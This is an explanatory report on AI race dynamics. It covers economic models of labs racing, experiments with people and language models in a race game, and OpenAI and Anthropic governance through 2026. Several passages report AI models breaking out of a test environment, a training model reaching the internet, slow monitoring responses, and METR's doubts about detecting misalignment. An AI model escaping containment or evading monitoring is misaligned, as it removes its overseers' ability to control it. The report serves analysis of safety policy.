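In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race. The same reasoning keeps Lab A racing in the two-lab example.

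The effect of extra money or computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can still lower the danger because they spend some of it on safety, but with many firms it raises the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only two or three labs.

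How similar the labs are may matter as well as how many there are. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are closely correlated. If they are right, the field's concentration on scaling could make a race to the bottom more likely, and it also carries the risk that all the labs fail together.

### When would a racing lab accept a delay?

Gan asks how much safety a month's delay would have to buy before a racing lab accepted it. Suppose N equal labs are racing. V is the amount by which the total hazard would fall if every lab took one more month. (Hazard here is a monthly rate that adds up over time. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.)

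If only one lab delays, the total hazard falls by V/N, because that lab creates only one Nth of it. The lab also pays two costs:

- **Waiting.** It receives its reward a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- **Losing ground.** The labs compete for a prize, Π, which goes to whichever one comes to lead the market. Each lab also has a business worth B, which it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much the market rewards being early. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of the prize by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N), which reduces the value of everything it stands to gain by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB).

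The lab accepts the delay if V/N is larger than the sum of these costs. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. All of V then counts and no lab falls behind, so the condition is just V > r. The table uses Gan's values of r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 7.5 percent a month and Π = 3B.

| | Nr | Contest term | Hazard cut needed per month of delay | Computing used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
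|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Three racing labs would therefore reject a delay that cut the hazard by 8 percent, although acting together they would accept one that cut it by 0.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from the contest, since the hazard externality adds only (N − 1)r, or 0.5 percent with three labs.

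But the externality matters more than one might expect from that figure, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to that danger. With both the contest and the externality, the labs in Gan's model put 50 percent of their computing into capability research. They put in 0.33 percent if he removes only the contest and 3.1 percent if he removes only the externality.

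The table assumes that, at any given pace, the number of labs doesn't affect how dangerous the industry is. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, a lab's incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens with more. Total danger still rises with each added lab, at least up to five.

### What would slow the labs down

Gan applies the condition to a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule.

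The common rule nearly stops capability research, giving it less than a thousandth of the labs' computing power, while safety research continues. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. These rules are the best ones for the labs, but not necessarily for everyone, since Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and what customers would lose by getting better AI later.

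A single lab that holds back lowers the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of unilateral restraint, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on the prize, Π, and the number of labs, N. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs and a prize of 3B, the two quantities are equal, so the rivals don't change their speed. With four labs and the same prize, the rivals would want to speed up.

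Safety research can also lead labs to go faster. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of delay would then reduce the risk by less, so the labs would speed up and the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Requiring labs to spend more on safety has a similar side effect, which would limit what safety audits like those in the White House accord could achieve unless speed were also restricted.

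The most unexpected result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so the lab would bear the full danger it created.

The Bermuda rule for genome data worked partly in this way. But it didn't bind Celera, and American AI labs would have the same problem with foreign competitors, who could read their findings without publishing their own. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would also bring back part of the contest. Gan considers only the danger that AI acts against its developers' intentions, so the result doesn't account for people who might misuse the published findings.

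### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's model takes as inputs the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the 50 percent of computing that racing labs put into capability research. The first two come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three labs race at the scenario's pace. The model can therefore show what would follow if labs raced this fast, but not that they do.

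Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing labs then accept a month's delay only for a hazard cut of at least 1.7 percent, which is about seven times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. The benefit of the common rule is smaller but still large, as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's share of that benefit falls from 65 to 44 percent, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove the contest and the externality.

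No value of κ fits if the chance is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then so small that discounting and the externality alone push the labs beyond 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume that labs develop AI at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous. Someone who accepts the lower figures could still believe that labs race too fast, but would have less reason to blame the prize.

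### Rivals who can respond

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's changes. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and there is no danger while neither firm's capability is ahead of it. Once either firm's capability gets ahead, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's.

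Suppose both firms start level with safety. If they race forever, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but disasters that would end them occur at a rate of λ. With a discount rate of r, each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit. If they pace themselves to stay level with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster, and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit.

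If r = 0.05, α − β = 0.02 and g = 0.5, pacing makes each firm worth 1/0.04, or 25 times its annual profit. Racing makes it worth 1/(0.03 + λ), which is 33 times its annual profit if the hazard λ is zero, 25 times if λ is 0.01 and 20 times if λ is 0.02. So joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the hazard is above 1 percent a year.

Below 1 percent, racing is the only stable outcome. Either firm can secure at least the value of racing by going ahead on its own, so an agreement to pace wouldn't last. Above 1 percent, both firms can keep pacing if each would respond to a breach by racing. But racing can also persist, because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens may gain nothing by slowing down.

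Permanent racing is no longer stable when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 3 percent a year if α is 0.06. A firm that is slightly ahead then does better by waiting at the safety level for a while, even if its rival will never stop, because neither is in danger until the rival catches up. The threshold is higher for slowing alone than for slowing together because a firm that slows alone gives up all of its own growth, α. When both slow, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress and so loses only α − β.

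The middle range is like the stag hunt in the two-lab example, but the outcome also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the firms do better by continuing to race than by waiting for safety to catch up, so pacing is easier to begin early.

Higher hazard favours restraint in this model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that it has no effect. That paper also cites work suggesting that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, and so invest less in reducing it. This would weaken the case for pacing, because Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favours racing when the hazard grows with the distance from safety.

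Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier, while Gan finds that more productive safety research makes labs race harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that paces itself can advance as fast as safety does, so it gives up less growth when safety research speeds up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, joint pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. In Gan's model, every speed carries some danger, and labs have less reason to wait when that danger falls. Which model fits better probably depends on whether anyone can tell how much capability current safety methods can handle.

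### Does secrecy make a race safer?

Companies can use a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals notice a breach only after the delay, when the firm that cheated already has a permanent lead.

In the example above, with α = 0.06, β = 0.04 and a hazard of 1.2 percent a year, pacing can last only if the delay is shorter than about two and a half years. At a hazard of 2 percent, racing is less attractive, so pacing can last with delays of up to almost 16 years. These limits are long because the example describes a slow industry. If growth, discounting and hazard were all ten times as fast, the limits would be about three months and a year and a half. Above the upper hazard threshold, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with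 access to a firm's unreleased models could shorten the delay.

In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. One reason is that its teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to work out whether taking a risk would win the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back and to respond if it isn't.

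The information in the 2013 model is about how good each team is, while in the 2026 model it is about what each firm has done. A regulator might try to reveal only what labs do, for example by checking how much computing power each one uses for capability research without publishing how good its models are.

This would not completely resolve the conflict, because labs that keep to the same pace may end up level, and they will all know it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are level are in the most dangerous position possible, because they take no precautions at all when Δ = 0. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two level firms can keep pacing indefinitely. Transparency therefore seems likely to help if labs can see a breach quickly and have a credible response to it. Otherwise, labs may only learn how close the race is.

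### People in a laboratory race

Unlike people, the players in these models calculate their interests perfectly. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 point for safe development.

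A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players shared the prize if they were tied. The winner, or either player after a tie, could then lose all their points in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people.

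The researchers had predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but they found no difference. They had also expected people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test to take more risks in the race, but these people did not.

The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points, with only a 10 percent chance of losing them even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That player averages about 99 points with a 90 percent maximum and 103 with a 60 percent maximum, so an occasional risk is almost equally rewarding in both groups.

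After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. In their most detailed analysis, when a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe rather than safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 65 percent. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

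Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the title, but the evidence for it is weaker. Among players who had just made a safe move, the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that left out the first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

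The game also gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe moves without risking one. A real lab that is behind may have a similar incentive if it expects to go out of business anyway, but unlike a losing player, it could still cause an accident.

A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no hazard externality, and the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to protect a rival or the public. It does suggest that one careless competitor can make another careless even when each would suffer the consequences of their own accidents. A common rule would help by making the first unsafe move less likely.

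### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. People had chosen unsafe development 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. The seven models in the comparison ranged from much more cautious than people to much less cautious.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
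|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but its choices followed no clear pattern, whereas people reacted mainly to their rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 made an unsafe choice almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Individual people varied much more than copies of any one model, so a few models could not stand in for a group of human players.

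Instructions had a much larger effect than the race itself. When the researchers described the company's executive as willing to take risks rather than cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to take risks predicted almost nothing.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, and risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against the theories in which more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payments and made the instructions longer.

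Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), as the human study would suggest. When the researchers described the executive as a risk-taker, it took more risks when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent), probably because unsafe moves are faster, so players who often make them tend to end up in front. The human data have the same problem: nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

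It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required working out how a move changed the state of the race. When it was given the correct arithmetic for each choice, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

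## OpenAI and Anthropic: company missions under competition

Founders can try to make a company careful by writing caution into its purpose and rules, much as the researchers wrote it into their instructions to the language models in the race game. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did this, and both companies have since had to decide what to do when caution might mean losing customers, investors or a lead.

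### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. OpenAI had no shareholders, so its board could stop a project without owing anyone a profit.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage before AGI might become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise like this would usually make the race safer because it removes a competitor and makes losing less bad.

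But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close that rival is to AGI, and what counts as AGI. Nobody outside the company has a clear way to enforce the promise. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, although the company has competed for years with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, with the non-profit's board still in control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI now depended on Microsoft for computers and on employees whose stakes would be worth a lot if it kept growing.

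### The five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to Techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

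The remark about the mission was defensible, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity shouldn't preserve a company it believes has become harmful. But if OpenAI had collapsed after the directors removed Altman, most of its researchers would have carried on their work at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority to stop it.

The episode is a weaker test of mission against competition than people often assume. The directors never named a dangerous project that they wanted to halt. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. If so, the board lacked the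 information it needed to use its power to stop a launch.

### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, for use over four years. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added computing power. If the total grew at the industry's rate of about 3.3 times a year, the share would fall to 6 percent after one year and less than 2 percent after two.

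OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders left. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team could ask for computing power but could not delay a product. Whoever allocated computing power could stop the team's safety research by using that power for something else.

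OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month, after compressing its safety review into one week. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but according to Techyes, another representative admitted that this was not the best way to do it.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business, saying it needed to raise more money on ordinary terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to challenge the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

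The business became a public benefit corporation that October, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who may consider only the mission on safety questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own standards.

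The mission affected the outcome in this case because state officials had legal power to enforce it. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and a committee that can stop a release still has to learn of a problem in time.

### The warnings before July 2026

On September 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environment in July. They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further protections. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the story. The executives who received the warning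 were also responsible for the release date, as were the people warned before the *Challenger* launch.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but accepted that it had to improve faster. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

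Executives in a large company hear many warnings, and people tend to remember the ones that came true. But staff also received a more specific warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity by the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the people on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident eight days later, on July 5.

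Soon after disclosing the incident, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by CTech. This could mean that safety had lost influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* suggests instead that a central team's warnings can end up filed and forgotten, and that risk specialists may achieve more beside the engineers who build the models. Either arrangement could work, but specialists who report to a product's managers will find it harder to tell those managers to stop.

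### How OpenAI stopped its own training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. For example, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions.

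On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this only the night before. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The extra monitoring used computing equal to about 20 percent of the computing it covered.

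Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It is less clear that the written rule caused the pause. Experts had told Fortune that the models in the July incident might already have crossed a line that required a pause (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI judged for itself whether it had crossed the line and whether its new safeguards were good enough. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level. By September 11 Astra was on the market, and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

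The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20 a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. That was much shorter than the eight days in the summer, but five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it looked for the cause and added two more barriers.

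OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the system that resulted from these events. The table follows a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and code | Training it to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
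| Release | Customers use it | Training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI wants this evidence presented as a safety case, a structured argument that the danger is acceptably low. In September, OpenAI still called safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and a safety case for a model can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

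A central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order. In June, however, the people on call saw the alert and chose not to give that order. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making jobs stop automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, but the response to less obvious dangers still depends on someone's judgment.

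### Anthropic's trust and its changed promise

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they do not run it or order training to stop. They can change who sits on the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience suggests that trustees who used their power against a popular chief executive would also need the staff's support.

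In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive put it more bluntly in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

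Six months later, OpenAI paused alone for two weeks and still had more demand for Astra than it could serve. This suggests that a single company can pause briefly without serious harm to its business, and Anthropic could have promised at least that. It doesn't refute Anthropic's position, since a year-long pause would do far more harm.

The new policy also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which Anthropic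 calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Anthropic also largely sets and grades its own goals, so the value of its reports depends on its judgment.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined that judgment in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk could stop being low as soon as Anthropic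 trains a much more capable model.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Customers and investors, who see only the public version, would therefore have been too reassured. (Anthropic has since offered to embed outside evaluators in the company, which could give them a fuller view.)

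### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it raised about $81 billion and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

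Investors who have read that warning have little reason to complain that a safety pause surprised them, and the money they invested makes a pause easier for Anthropic to afford. The offering covered only about 5 percent of the company, so the new shareholders can't easily take control. But a falling share price makes every delay visible, and employees who own shares lose money when it falls. In September Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which implies that he thought a listing would make them harder. Anthropic has still postponed its next main training run despite its listing.

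### Should a safeguard depend on what rivals do?

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commonly promise in their safety policies to halt development when safeguards fall behind. Some policies also let a company loosen a safeguard if a rival does not use it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened the exception in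 the second version of its policy to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

A numerical example shows why such a clause can be reasonable. Suppose people who want to misuse AI have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe if at least one capable model will help them, and a 0.2 percent chance if every model refuses. Once Lab B sells a capable model without filters, the chance is 2 percent whatever Lab A does. Lab A's filters then no longer protect anyone, but they still cost money and annoy honest customers, some of whom may move to Lab B.

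The argument fails if the danger comes from the models themselves. Suppose that each poorly monitored model has a 2 percent chance a year of escaping control. If Lab B has one such model and Lab A follows with another, the chance of at least one escape rises from 2 percent to almost 4 percent. A clause tied to rivals' conduct therefore makes some sense for filters against misuse, but very little for containing and monitoring a lab's own models. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would allow weaker filters and rule out weaker containment and monitoring if OpenAI applied it strictly, but the company makes that judgment itself, when it has a commercial reason to find the added risk small.

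Such clauses could also start a race to the bottom, with each lab citing the other to justify loosening its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective would prevent this between two honest labs that both adopted it, because only the more careful lab could loosen its safeguards, and it would have to remain the more careful one. But if a third developer had no safeguards, the clauses would allow both labs to drop almost all of theirs.

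Anthropic's 2026 revision reversed the starting point. Under the earlier policy, it began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if it had evidence that a rival was careless. It now commits to less, and has to do more only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. The two approaches would lead to the same result if labs could see each other's safeguards perfectly, but they often can't, and the starting point then tends to decide the outcome. However, Anthropic has also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, which might encourage labs to improve.

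### Orders and missions

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that leaders can use a chain of command to stop work in one company within days, even when its rivals carry on. But those leaders also decide when the work restarts, and the August pause lasted only two weeks and the September pause only 11 days. Both pauses also came after a public scandal, when carelessness had become damaging to the company. Earlier in the year, leaders had used the same chain of command to keep the tests on schedule.

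A company's mission is hard to act on. In their November 2023 dispute, OpenAI's directors and employees both claimed to be defending the company's mission. A company that wants to keep developing AI can also argue, as Anthropic does, that it must stay at the frontier to do safety research and influence the rules. This may be true, but the same argument would support continuing in almost any race, so it gives a company little help in deciding when to stop.

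The best example of a company putting its mission ahead of competition comes from Anthropic's early history. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI development. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

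## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI by agreement

Anthropic acted alone when it held back the first Claude. In the summer of 2026, many people at the frontier labs began asking for limits that would apply to all the labs. They wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### From a staff statement to a chief executive's plan

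The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28. A copy of the signatory list from that day has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Gottheimer, a congressman who supported the statement, reported more than 1,300 by August 4 (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

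The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. That probably helped attract signatures, because people who disagreed about when to slow down could still agree to prepare for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported.

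The AI race seemed to slow for a few weeks in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers may not overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training that month. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them. The slowdown ended in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

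On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow frontier AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favourably. Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed commitments from the leaders of several labs. Later that month the labs faced an antitrust suit, and on September 29 six companies signed an accord at the White House.

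### Why 2026 and not 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody knew what to do with the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two and they used it well.

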